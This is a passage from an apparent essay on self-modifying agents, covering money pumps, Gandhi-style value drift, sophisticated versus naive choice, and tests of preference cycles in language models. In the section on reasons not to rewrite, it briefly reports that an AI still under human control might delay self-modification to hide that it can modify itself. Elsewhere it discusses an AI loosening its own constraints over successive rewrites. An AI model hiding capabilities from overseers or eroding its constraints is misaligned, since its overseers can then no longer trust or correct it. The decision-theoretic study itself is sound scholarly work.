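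A myopic Gandhi would weigh each pill separately and keep swallowing them. Alexander's Gandhi instead plans to take five pills and stop, because he would be comfortable at 95% but no lower. But 95%-Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth, and he cares a little less about pacifism. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a version 5% more murderous than himself, 95%-Gandhi is happy to go down to 90%.

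The plan fails before the sixth pill. By the same principle, 99%-Gandhi is already willing to go down to 94%, and 98%-Gandhi to 93%. After each pill, Gandhi is willing to take five more. If each pill removes one percentage point, then after a hundred pills he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

Alexander suggests that Gandhi swear an oath to stop at five, or hand his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. A naive Gandhi would see no need for either, because he already expects to stop at five.

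*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to an AI system that improves itself by loosening one of its constraints. The original system is confident that it will still respect the constraint perfectly at 95% of the initial strength. Its successor reasons the same way from its new starting point and loosens the constraint to 95% of 95%, or 90.25%. At that rate, the constraint falls below half its original strength after fourteen rounds. Forbidding the system to change the same parameter twice in a row wouldn't solve the problem, because the extra willingness to change it might show up many versions later.

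A reader of the post objected that almost any AI would want to avoid such drift, so its designers needn't solve the problem in advance. The author replied that a system of roughly human intelligence might wrongly judge a small change to be safe. Both could be right, because a naive agent can strongly oppose where it is heading and still take every step, expecting to stop.

### Two causes of drift

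The self-torturer and Gandhi both drift a long way by small steps, but for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates problems that come from stable but intransitive preferences from those that come from changing preferences. The self-torturer's preferences are stable and intransitive. He would compare any two settings the same way at any point in the series, so fixing his preferences would achieve nothing. Gandhi's preferences change as he takes the pills, though they may be coherent after each one, and fixing them after the fifth would end the drift.

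The self-torturer and Gandhi also differ in how they see the result. At setting 1,000, the self-torturer would give back all the money to return to 0, though his preferences would then lead him to start raising the setting again. The last Gandhi does not want to go back, and something went wrong only by the standards of the earlier Gandhis. In Two-Step Rewrite, D2 is in the same position as the last Gandhi. An agent's satisfaction with its current design is therefore poor evidence that the rewrites leading to it went well.

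Preferences can also change without any pill, simply because time passes, as they do in Tuesday or Wednesday. Alexander compares Gandhi to someone playing a computer game at midnight who decides to play for ten more minutes, makes the same decision at 12:10, and is still playing at sunrise. An agent could have both problems at once if its preferences were cyclic to begin with and each rewrite also changed them.

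### Why neither agent pays for a lock

The naive agent's refusal to pay for the lock in Three Offers follows from a more general argument. If a lock only removes options, any choices the agent plans to make after paying for it could also be made without it, saving the fee. The naive agent assumes that it would carry out either plan, so it prefers the cheaper one. With cyclic preferences, the argument needs one more condition: whenever the agent prefers the more expensive outcome to some alternative, it must also prefer the cheaper outcome to that alternative. A meets this condition relative to A⁻, so A covers A⁻. The same reasoning applies to a repair like the rewrite on Monday, whose only benefit is to prevent a choice that the naive agent doesn't expect to make.

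However, a naive agent might accept a lock if someone paid it to. If someone offered the original Gandhi one extra dollar to have the supply of pills cut off after the fifth, he should agree, since he thinks he is giving up nothing. 95%-Gandhi would refuse the same offer, because he now plans to take five more. A myopic agent would also accept the dollar, but it would do so for any lock, including one that prevented a rewrite it would badly want later.

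Both agents can judge the offer in front of them, but neither can reliably predict where the series leads. A myopic agent makes no forecast. A naive agent can say where it plans to stop, but the plan changes as it goes. Gandhi plans to stop at 95% before the first pill, at 94% after it and at 93% after the next. Anyone who wrote these answers down would soon see that the stopping point keeps moving. If Gandhi treated that record as evidence about what he would do next, he would no longer be choosing naively.

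## Sophisticated choice: working backwards through one's successors

If Gandhi used the record of how his stopping points had moved to predict what he would do after the next pill, he would be choosing as a sophisticated agent does. The idea comes from economics, where Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) describes a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over a period and starts on whatever plan looks best today. Unless she discounts exponentially, a different plan will usually look best when she reconsiders later, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

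A consumer who doesn't notice the problem will typically be a spendthrift. One who does can precommit, by closing off later options or arranging a penalty for straying. (Strotz's epigraph is Ulysses' order to his crew to bind him.) Or she can treat her future disobedience as a constraint, like her budget, and choose the best plan she will actually follow. In 1968 the economist Robert Pollak distinguished consumers who plan this way, whom he called sophisticated, from naive ones.

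### Backward induction over successors

A sophisticated agent finds the best plan that it will follow by backward induction. Gustafsson cites an early use of the method from 1875, by the mathematician Arthur Cayley. For a tree with a last choice on every branch, it goes as follows:

1. Go to the last choice nodes and work out what the agent would choose at each.
2. Replace each of these nodes with the outcome of that choice.
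3. The nodes just before them now lead straight to outcomes. Solve these in the same way, and continue back to the first node.

If the agent can modify itself, step 1 must use the preferences of the design in force at that node. At the node before, an earlier design then ranks the predicted outcome by its own preferences. In Two-Step Rewrite, for instance, D1's preferences determine what happens after D0 becomes D1, but D0 judges that outcome by its own preferences.

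The prediction must also use the successor's choice rule, since that rule is part of the successor's design. A sophisticated agent that installs a naive successor must therefore predict naive choices.

An agent can also reach the same answer by repeatedly observing its own behavior and adjusting to it. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, studied agents that must decide when to stop, such as a gambler in a casino. The gambler may plan to continue while winning and stop when losing, then do the opposite. Suppose she observes how she actually behaves, chooses her best action at each point on the assumption that she will behave that way again, and then repeats the process with her new behavior. In a problem with T periods, her choices match those of a sophisticated agent after at most T − 1 rounds. She gets the last real choice right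 from the start, and each round extends the correct part of her behavior back by at least one step.

This procedure requires the agent to face the same problem repeatedly. A self-modifying agent may have only one run, because by the end of it the agent has replaced the design that would learn from the experience. A program could perhaps get around this by running copies of itself in simulation.

### Paying to keep a design

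In Three Offers, the agent's preferences are cyclic and stay the same throughout. Working from the last offer to the first gives the following choices.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines, given its later choices | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A | C |
| 2 | B | C | B |
| 1 | A⁻ | B | A⁻ |

At the third offer the agent would become C, because it prefers C to A. Declining the second offer therefore leads to C, so the agent would accept that offer and become B, which it prefers to C. Declining the first offer therefore leads to B. The agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays the fee and locks design A.

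The agent could have kept A without paying by declining all three offers. But it can't count on itself to do that, because at the third offer it would want to become C. So it pays to protect itself against its own later choices, even though the same design would make all of them.

Someone could object that the agent has done nothing wrong, since only A⁻ and B were really within its reach. Gustafsson agrees that the choice at the first node seems rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent can't rely on itself to keep A.

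Foresight makes this agent worse off than a myopic one, which ended up with C without paying. Both agents prefer C to A⁻. In the standard money pump, however, foresight helps. The sophisticated agent sees that it would accept A⁻ at the third offer. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between A⁻ and C, and it keeps C. At the first it is choosing between C and A, and it takes C. It stops after one trade and pays nothing.

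If the goods in the standard pump are designs, the sophisticated agent turns itself into C. So whether a sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences keeps its design or changes it depends on the order of the offers. An exploiter who controls that order can use the same kind of pump on cycles of any length. If small changes in money don't disturb the agent's preferences, a longer series of offers can make it pay more than $1 million for something it could have kept.

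Arif Ahmed has defended a variant of sophisticated choice called self-regulation. Where possible, it forbids any option that may lead to an outcome the agent would not have picked from all those available. Under the Uncovered-Choice Rule, A⁻ is the only outcome in Three Offers that the agent would not pick, so a self-regulating agent declines the lock and then becomes B. It has avoided paying for what it could have kept, but it ends up with an outcome it likes less than A⁻, and it knew this when it declined. I don't think this is much of an improvement. Gustafsson also constructs a pump, using gambles, that works against self-regulating agents.

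### Refusing a step because of the next one

In Two-Step Rewrite, D1 would become D2 if it had the chance. D0 values ending up as D2 at 2 and remaining D0 at 5, so it remains D0.

The naive D0 ended up with 2, so foresight gains it 3 here. But D0 still misses the outcome it likes best, D1 staying in charge for good, which it values at 6. It turns down the change to D1 only because D1 would then modify itself further.

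With different numbers, the same reasoning leads D0 to take a step it dislikes. When D0 assigns 5 to itself, 4 to D1 and 8 to D2, a sophisticated D0 becomes D1, as the naive one did, but only because it expects D1 to become D2. In Tuesday or Wednesday, prediction also changes what the agent has reason to do, because on Monday it foresees that it will take the 16.

Foresight can also stop a long drift. Suppose there are exactly a hundred of the pills described in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Each version of Gandhi wants as many more pills as possible, up to five, but would rather stop at once than end up taking more than five.

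A Gandhi who has taken 95 pills continues, because taking another would lead him to take five more in all, ending at 100. One who has taken 94 stops, because taking another would lead him to take six more. Those who have taken between 89 and 93 can therefore safely go on to 94, but the one who has taken 88 can't, so he stops too. The stopping points are 94, 88, 82 and so on in steps of six, down to 10 and 4. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and stops.

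After four pills, Gandhi would like a fifth, but he stops because he can see that it would lead him to take ten. He needs neither an oath nor a friend holding his possessions hostage to stop there. But this result is fragile because it depends on the total number of pills, including those he would never come close to taking. If there were 96 pills instead of a hundred, the stopping points would be 90, 84 and so on down to 0, and he would refuse the first pill.

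### Trusting a self that has already gone wrong

That dependence on distant nodes leads to the best-known objection to backward induction. In Three Offers, the agent gets a second offer only if it declines the lock, and by its own reasoning, declining would be irrational. The game theorist Ken Binmore asked in 1987 why an agent should expect to choose rationally at a point it can reach only by choosing irrationally. An agent that has just chosen irrationally might reasonably doubt that it will choose rationally next.

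Gustafsson accepts the objection for some trees. In one, an exploiter repeats offers that the agent has turned down, up to three offers in total. Under standard backward induction, the agent should accept the first trade, and it eventually pays for A. But if the agent expects to choose badly after accepting, then accepting is a mistake. The bad choices it expects would all come after that mistake, so nothing in the tree contradicts the expectation.

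This defense fails in Three Offers. Suppose the agent expects that, if it declines the lock, it will foolishly decline everything else and so keep A. Then declining the lock gets it A for free, so declining is rational. But then the agent reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, so it no longer has a reason to expect foolish choices there.

Gustafsson turns this into a proof. He assumes only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to be rational, at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice.

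Suppose first that the agent could reach all three offers that way. At the third it would become C. At the second it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and declining would be irrational. But it has to decline the second offer to reach the third, which contradicts the supposition. So at least one of the first two refusals must be irrational.

Now suppose that the agent could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. Then declining the lock was not irrational, so declining the second offer must be, and the agent would become B. The agent foresees this at the first offer, so it is choosing between A⁻ and B there. It prefers A⁻, so declining the lock would be irrational, which is another contradiction. Declining the lock must therefore be irrational.

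The proof works because the choice that backward induction recommends at each node ends the series. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who worked with Gustafsson on the original pump, had earlier defended backward induction for trees with this feature. Two-Step Rewrite has it too, since D0 ends the series by staying as it is. The case of Gandhi's pills lacks it, because each of the first four pills leads to another offer.

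Self-modification adds a difficulty that the proof doesn't address. In Gustafsson's trees, a rational choice leaves the agent as rational as before. But a rewrite can change the choice rule as well as the preferences, so a rational choice might install a careless successor. D0 can rely on its prediction about D1 only if it knows how D1 chooses, and it can't infer this merely from the rationality of its own choice. It could inspect D1's code, though, so it may know how D1 chooses better than a person knows how her future self will.

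### A loss without cycles or gaps

Some non-cyclic preferences also make a sophisticated agent pay to avoid its own later choices. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) apply the same choice rule to agents who have complete and transitive preferences but care how clear their evidence is.

Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black. No ordinary assignment of probabilities explains both preferences, because if red is less likely in the unknown urn, black must be more likely.

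Now suppose the agent will learn whether the two balls match. If they match, the two bets on either color pay the same, so it no longer prefers the known urn. If they differ, a bet on red from the unknown urn pays exactly when a bet on black from the known urn does. The agent must like a bet on one color from the known urn at least as much as a bet on the other. If that color is black, it likes red from the unknown urn at least as much as red from the known one, so its original preference between the bets on red disappears whatever it learns. If that color is red, its preference between the bets on black disappears in the same way.

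The money pump exploits this predictable change. The agent starts with a bet on the known urn that carries a small penalty. It can pay a small sum to keep this bet and avoid the news. Otherwise it learns whether the balls match, and can then swap its bet for the one on the unknown urn. Because of the penalty, it would swap whatever it learned. It foresees this and so pays, even though it could have kept its original bet without paying by refusing every offer.

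As in Three Offers, the agent pays because it expects to make a choice that it now dislikes. The recommended payment also ends the series, so Elga and Gustafsson need only the restricted form of backward induction that survives Binmore's objection. In an appendix, they use a different set of offers to make naive and myopic agents lose as well. Neither argument covers an agent that keeps to a plan it no longer likes.

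### Ties, gaps and series without an end

Backward induction requires a definite prediction at each node, and sometimes there isn't one. Suppose D1 is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming D2. If D0 becomes D1, it gets 6 if D1 stays as it is and 2 if D1 becomes D2. D0 can still decide if it can assign a probability p to D1 staying as it is. Becoming D1 is then worth 6p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds 5 only if p is above 3/4. If D1 breaks ties by a fixed rule in its code, D0 may be able to look up what D1 will do.

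Gaps in the present agent's own preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day beach holiday. She can keep it, or cancel and later choose between the painting course and a six-day holiday. She still has no preference between the course and either holiday. If she cancelled, she might choose the six-day holiday, and nothing in her preferences would count against that choice when she made it.

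Gustafsson proposes a cautious version of backward induction for such cases. Roughly, the agent should avoid an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. Canceling can't get Kay anything she prefers to seven days, but it might leave her with six, so she should keep her booking. The same rule would stop an agent with gaps in its preferences from modifying itself, in two steps that each seem acceptable, into a design it considers worse than its original one.

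He applies the rule even if the agent is certain how it would break the tie, because he thinks the rationality of canceling can't depend on what Kay would pick later. This seems too strict to me for a program with a known tie-breaking rule. Caution also doesn't fully protect an agent with gaps in its preferences. Gustafsson constructs a series of four offers in which such an agent pays at the first because it is cautious about the rest.

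Working backwards requires a last step to start from, so it can't be applied to a series that has none. Gustafsson considers an agent with ordinary preferences that gets an endless series of offers. Each adds a little money, and the agent can stop at any point and keep what it has. But if it accepts every offer, it must give everything back and pay an additional charge. The agent can't be rationally required to accept every offer, because if it were, it would foresee the charge at the first offer and decline. This argument doesn't determine where the agent should stop.

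The method has the same gap in the case of Gandhi's pills. Suppose that each pill removes 1% of his remaining pacifism, so the series never has to end, and that each Gandhi is willing to go up to five pills further but no more. The points at which he would stop could be 0, 6, 12, … pills, or 1, 7, 13, …, or any of four other sequences with the same spacing. In each sequence, every Gandhi's choice makes sense given what the later ones would do. When there were a hundred pills, working back from the last one settled which sequence he would follow, but in an endless series he needs some other reason to expect one of them.

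### How much foresight is worth

These small problems show that foresight can help or hurt, but not by how much in larger problems. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, answer this for agents whose only incoherence is giving too much weight to the present. The agent moves through a network of states from a start to a goal, and each step has a cost. At each state, the agent multiplies the cost of the next step by b, a number greater than 1, and leaves all later costs unchanged.

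Suppose, for example, that b is 2 and a task takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, doing the task immediately feels like 2 units. A naive agent expects to do it on Friday for 1.5, so it waits. On Friday, doing the task immediately feels like 3, which is more than 2.25, so the agent waits again and does it on Saturday. A sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that it would put the task off on Friday, so it compares 2 with 2.25 and does the task on Thursday.

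In a longer series of such delays, the naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the number of states. The sophisticated agent's cost is never more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the network.

The proof works backwards from the goal. Let S(x) be the sophisticated agent's total cost from state x, O(x) the lowest possible cost, and c(x, y) the cost of stepping from x to y. Suppose that the agent goes from x to y, while the cheapest route goes through z. Since the agent preferred y,

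S(x) ≤ b·c(x, y) + S(y) ≤ b·c(x, z) + S(z).

If the bound holds at z, then S(z) ≤ b·O(z), so the right-hand side is at most b·c(x, z) + b·O(z), which is b·O(x). The bound therefore holds at x too.

The sophisticated agent can do worse than the naive one on a particular problem, even though its worst-case guarantee is better. Keep b at 2, and suppose one route begins with a step costing 10. After that step, the agent can finish at once for 1, or take a free step first and then finish for 1.9. A second route begins with a free step and then costs 21.8. The naive agent expects to finish the first route for 1, so it perceives that route's cost as 20 + 1 = 21 and takes it. It then gives in to the free step and incurs a total cost of 11.9. The sophisticated agent foresees this lapse, perceives the first route's cost as 21.9, and takes the second for 21.8. Its total cost is 9.9 higher than the naive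 agent's, although the lapse it avoided would have added only 0.9.

The comparison reverses when the agent is collecting rewards instead of incurring costs. Suppose that it can take one of five rewards, worth 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and about 5.06, and must wait a step for each larger one. An immediate reward counts double. At the fourth reward, the agent would take the 3.375, which counts as 6.75, over the 5.06. At the third, it would therefore expect to get 3.375 by waiting, and would take the 2.25, which counts as 4.5. The same reasoning applies at the second and first rewards, so the sophisticated agent takes the first and gets 1. The naive agent keeps expecting to wait for the last reward, but takes the fourth and gets 3.375.

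A naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get only an exponentially small share. The sophisticated agent is right to be pessimistic about its later selves, but this pessimism gives each self a reason to take what it can.

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider agents that know they are biased but misjudge by how much. When minimizing costs, an agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one. An agent that overestimates its bias factor, believing it to be b′, incurs at most b′ times the lowest possible cost. An agent minimizing costs is therefore safer expecting too much misbehavior from its later selves than too little.

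These guarantees don't extend directly to agents like D0. The selves in the network agree about everything except how much extra weight to give the step in front of them. D1 may disagree with D0 about what is worth having at all, and no single factor b limits how bad its choices could be by D0's standards.

### Small errors that grow

An agent with coherent preferences can still do badly over a long series of rewrites if it optimizes imperfectly. Tětek and colleagues start from the self-modifying agent of Everitt and colleagues and let it make small mistakes. Its first choice may fall short of the best available expected value by up to ε. That choice also installs a successor, so this limit has to cover any losses its successors cause later.

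The trouble comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t looks like only γᵗ⁻¹·δ from step 1. The agent's choice satisfies the original standard as long as this discounted loss is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. No loss can exceed the most that the agent could ever obtain, 1/(1 − γ), so the worst expected loss at step t is

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. It passes 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and reaches its ceiling of 10 after about 67 steps. By then, the successor's choices may be as bad as possible according to the original utility function. This is a worst case, but Tětek and colleagues show that the loss can come within a factor of γ of the bound.

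Other imperfections don't build up in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. A perfect optimizer's losses from slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor also have a limit that doesn't rise with time. Such an agent may pursue a slightly wrong goal, but it won't install a successor that pursues that goal less well.

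The deteriorating agent keeps the same utility function throughout the calculation, so its preferences are coherent. It fails through error, and a perfect optimizer with the same preferences would lose nothing. D0, by contrast, predicts D1 correctly and still can't get the outcome it values at 6.

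## Whether foresight leads an incoherent agent to repair its preferences

If D0 could edit D1, it would remove D1's wish to become D2. An agent with cyclic or shifting preferences might treat its incoherence the same way, as a fault that it expects to pay for and can afford to remove. The argument goes as follows:

1. The agent foresees that its present design will lead to a loss, as measured by its present preferences.
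2. A coherent design would avoid the loss.
3. Installing the coherent design costs less than the loss.
4. So the agent installs the coherent design.

A naive agent doesn't accept the first premise, because it expects to keep to its plan. Even for a sophisticated agent, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Something easier than rewriting its preferences might avoid the loss, or several coherent designs might avoid it and leave the agent with no way to choose between them.

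### An incentive that depends on exposure

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere better. Competitors and natural selection push agents to drop such preferences, but only where someone is already exploiting them. A self-improving AI could search its own structure for every possible weakness. Omohundro concludes that it would have an incentive to remove all of them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources", and would end up maximizing expected utility.

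According to the same lecture, AI systems will also want to preserve their utility functions, with a few odd exceptions. An agent may want to change its function if the function refers to the agent's own stored copy of it, or if the function is so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable storage. In a conflict, an agent may also deter an attacker by visibly acquiring a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself. This does not settle what an incoherent agent should preserve, since it has no single utility function.

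Armstrong (2015), in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, describes the incentive as a "pressure". Subject to a list of caveats, an expected-utility maximizer has no reason to change its preferences, while an agent of any other kind is under pressure to become one, or at least to behave exactly as one would. The pressure comes from money pumps, so it grows with the number of pumps the agent is likely to meet. An agent that makes a single decision is under no pressure, and one that makes trillions of related decisions is under a great deal. (Armstrong takes completeness for granted, so this is a claim about cycles and violations of independence rather than gaps.)

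A simple inequality captures the idea. Suppose an agent expects to face n situations, each with a probability p of costing it L, and the rewrite costs c. Rewriting is then better than doing nothing if

n·p·L > c.

If each situation carries a 1% chance of losing 1 unit and the rewrite uses 50 units, the agent gains from the rewrite only if it expects to face more than 5,000 such situations.

Foresight also changes L. In the standard money pump, a sophisticated agent stops after one trade and pays nothing, so it has no reason to repair its preferences because of that pump. A myopic agent loses money in the same pump and would gain more from a repair, but it wouldn't consider making one because it can't foresee the loss. Some other pumps work against agents with foresight too.

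### Buying patience on Monday

The argument works best in the Tuesday or Wednesday case. On Monday, a sophisticated agent foresees that it will take the 16 on Tuesday, which is worth 8 to it on Monday. If it rewrites itself to keep Monday's discount weights, 1/(1 + t + m), it will wait for the 30, which is worth 10. So on Monday it should be willing to pay any fee below 2 for the rewrite. If the fee comes out of Wednesday's payment instead, it can be anything below 6, because (30 − 6)/3 = 8. The rewritten agent would still wait on Tuesday despite the deduction, because it uses Monday's weights.

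Miller and Yampolskiy arrive at this rewrite by considering an agent open to blackmail. Such an agent might benefit from acquiring a dislike of giving in, provided the blackmailer could see the change. More generally, an agent may gain by changing its preferences if the change improves how other agents behave, and an agent whose preferences shift can regard its later selves as other agents. Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that such an agent can't simply accept its Tuesday self deciding differently, because if it did, the weights it uses on Monday wouldn't really be its own.

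All three premises hold here. Monday's preferences are coherent on their own, so they determine both the size of the loss and which design should replace the present one. Tuesday's agent won't undo the change, because by then it agrees with Monday's agent.

But the agent wouldn't pay for coherence alone. A design that discounts exponentially and counts each day half as much as the day before is coherent, yet on Tuesday it would value the 30 at 15 and take the 16. Monday's agent would therefore pay nothing for this design. Waiting requires a daily discount factor above 16/30, or about 0.53. The date of the rewrite matters too. If the agent first froze its weights on Tuesday, it would be just as coherent but would take the 16, because the 16 is worth more under Tuesday's weights.

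The rewrite also changes much more than one choice. Without it, the agent would always count tomorrow half as much as today, but with it the agent counts tomorrow 2/3 as much on Tuesday and 101/102 as much after a hundred days. The agent wanted to win 2 on one occasion, and it has become very patient as a result. On Monday it doesn't object to this, because it already gives these relative weights to days that far ahead.

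### Reasons not to rewrite

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI with shifting preferences might still leave them alone, at least at first. For example, its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, perhaps because they believed they had got it right. Or the change may be possible but take too many resources. Because the universe is expanding, an AI racing to capture distant resources permanently loses some of them every nanosecond it spends on anything else. An AI still under human control might also wait, to avoid revealing that it can modify itself. The last two are reasons only to delay the repair.

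The agent may also dislike the change itself. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who wants to marry an extremely charitable person but dislikes how such people put strangers ahead of their families. She could remove the conflict by ceasing to mind neglect from the person she loves, but she might reasonably refuse. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that satisfies modification-independence, which means it cares only about what happens in the world, but real agents may not.

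Relativity complicates m, the time since the rewrite, because clocks run at different rates for observers who move at different speeds. Suppose a rewritten agent sends a copy of itself to another star, and the copy returns having aged one day while the original has aged a hundred. The copy counts tomorrow 2/3 as much as today and the original counts it 101/102 as much, so the two disagree about what to put off. A later self that is only partly bound by the old weights might travel fast on purpose to change how much time has passed for it.

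The last reason, which weakens the argument most, is that the agent may be able to control its later self without changing its preferences. It could arrange on Monday for the 16 to be unavailable. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest a more drastic method, reducing the future self's intelligence or corrupting its information. Knowing that its predecessor could think better, the later self might defer to its predecessor's wishes. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, and that it fails if the later self will face too many kinds of situations for the agent to give instructions in advance.

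Markets offer another solution if the rewards are money. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, whatever its underlying tastes. Suppose the rate is 10% a day. On Tuesday, the agent can choose the 30, borrow 27 against it, and repay 29.70 on Wednesday. It then has 27 on Tuesday instead of 16. On Monday, this prospect is worth at least 13.5, more than either original option. The agent's preferences still shift from day to day, but they no longer make it worse off in this choice.

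### A lock instead of a repair

Two-Step Rewrite shows that a repair may add very little. D0 gets 5 by staying as it is and would get 6 if D1 stayed in charge, so it would give up anything less than 1 for a lock that took effect as soon as it became D1. D1 would still want to become D2 but would be unable to. D0 and D1 would still disagree, but D0 would lose only what it gave up for the lock.

In Three Offers, the sophisticated agent buys a lock. Suppose it could instead pay to replace its cyclic preferences with the ranking A, then B, then C. It would then decline every offer and keep design A. The lock and the repair both leave it with design A minus a payment, so it should choose whichever is cheaper.

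Unlike a repair, a lock also rules out useful rewrites later. And one lock or precommitment may deal with only one situation. Suppose that, with every amount measured on Monday, the agent loses 0.5 by committing to wait, 1.5 by freezing its weights, and 2 from each conflict it doesn't prevent. If it expects one conflict, it should make the commitment. If it expects ten, it would lose 5 by making ten commitments but only 1.5 by freezing its weights. A long series of similar losses may therefore justify a general change, but a single foreseen loss rarely does.

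### Which ranking should replace a cycle?

The second premise is harder to apply to cyclic preferences, because several coherent designs are available. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can break the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences. Suppose that it does so before Three Offers begins, at no cost, and that a new ranking doesn't change the work each version does.

| Preference it reverses | New ranking, best first | What it does in Three Offers | Result |
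|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Declines everything | A |
| B over C | C, A, B | Accepts the third offer | C |
| A over B | B, C, A | Accepts the second offer | B |

Each repair avoids the fee. But choosing a repair amounts to choosing between A, B and C, and the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so its preferences among the repairs are cyclic too. By its present preferences, the repair that leads to B is worse than paying for the lock, because it prefers A⁻, the outcome of paying, to B.

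The agent could choose first between two of the repairs, and then between the one it picks and the third. If it has foresight, the order determines the result. Suppose it starts with the repairs that lead to A and B. It predicts that it would next choose C over A, but B over C. Its first choice is therefore in effect between C and B, and it ends up with B. By the same reasoning, starting with B and C leads to C, and starting with C and A leads to A. An agent facing the first order would rather skip the procedure and pay for the lock.

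The program that compares its versions on speed, accuracy and running cost has the same problem. A natural repair is to give each version 3 points for best, 2 for second and 1 for worst on each criterion, but then all three total 6. Counting speed double ranks them A, B, C, counting accuracy double ranks them C, A, B, and counting running cost double ranks them B, C, A. The program's old rule of preferring whichever version wins on two of the three criteria gives it no basis for choosing the weights. It could coherently accept the tie, but it would then no longer care which version it became.

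Armstrong recognizes this problem in his post. He writes that the agent's preferences don't determine the outcome by themselves, because it also depends on further preferences about how to resolve conflicts and on practical limits. An agent short of memory may settle on different stable preferences from one short of computing power. Even an agent that almost maximizes some function u may end up maximizing something else. We can therefore know that an incoherent agent is under pressure to become coherent and still know very little about what it will want afterwards.

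A general change also has a disadvantage here that it didn't have on Monday. If the agent adopts the ranking A, B, C to save one small fee, it will afterwards refuse every free swap from A to C, and each refusal is a loss by its present preferences. On Tuesday or Wednesday, the present agent approves of every choice the rewritten agent will make.

### More coherent or less?

A cyclic agent might also doubt that the pump has harmed it. In the standard version, it considers each of its three swaps an improvement, and only the direct comparison of A with A⁻ shows a loss. It is unclear why the agent should reform because of this one comparison when it preferred the result of every swap. If its preferences also conflict about reform, it is unclear whether it has more reason to become coherent than to become less so.

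Suppose an agent considers an hour of computing time worth exactly one unit of storage, and also worth exactly two. If its indifference carries over from one comparison to the next, it is also indifferent between one unit and two, and similar steps may connect almost anything it values to almost anything else. Every reform of its preferences would then look equally good to it. But an incoherent agent's indifference may not carry over in this way, since someone with a small inconsistency about storage doesn't usually become indifferent to everything.

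A⁻ is A with less money, so all three repaired rankings place A above A⁻. Each of the other comparisons is reversed in one of the three. An agent that doesn't know how to repair its preferences can therefore still be confident that it wasted the fee, which partly answers the original question. This seems right to me, but it supports avoiding waste, and coherence is only one way to do that.

An agent with foresight can even prefer a cruder design. Suppose that before the first of the Three Offers, the sophisticated agent could switch off its foresight for free. As a myopic agent, it would become C without paying. It prefers C to A⁻, so it should make the switch. Its preferences would still be cyclic, and it would then lose money in the standard pump.

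Uncertainty about the future gives an agent more reason to become coherent. The myopic design does well in Three Offers and badly elsewhere, while in any finite series of offers a coherent agent that plans correctly never pays for what it could have kept. That protection is worth having if the agent has no idea what offers are coming, and this is the best support for Omohundro's claim about possible weaknesses. But a possible weakness matters only in proportion to how likely it is to cause a loss, and the agent must weigh that risk against all the swaps that a repaired ranking would make it refuse.

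### Asking language models about their own cycles

Experiments on language models are relevant to parts of this argument. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for cycles in two models' preferences among cards in Dominion, a deck-building game. They drew 50 random sets of six cards, described a state of the game, and asked the model to choose between the cards in each pair. They then showed the model a cycle in its answers and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle. To allow for the effects of wording, they phrased the question three ways, each with a "keep" and a "remove" version.

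GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than the older GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to remove them 100% of the time under all six wordings. The cycles probably didn't come from ignorance of the game, since both models nearly always picked the strictly better card when there was one.

This is some evidence that a more capable model will reject a cycle when someone points it out. But the models didn't have to discover the cycle, predict a loss or give anything up for a repair, and their answers didn't change them. The hardest step is deciding which preference in a cycle was mistaken, and Dominion makes this easy because cards can be judged by how much they help a player win. The agent in Three Offers has no further aim of this kind to help it decide.

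Later work disagrees about how coherent these models are to begin with. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a single utility function predicts a model's choices more accurately as models get larger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied a stricter test. They took 100 statements from the earlier work and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers one outcome to another should still prefer that outcome after it is improved, so the model should never choose a statement less often as the versions get better.

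| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

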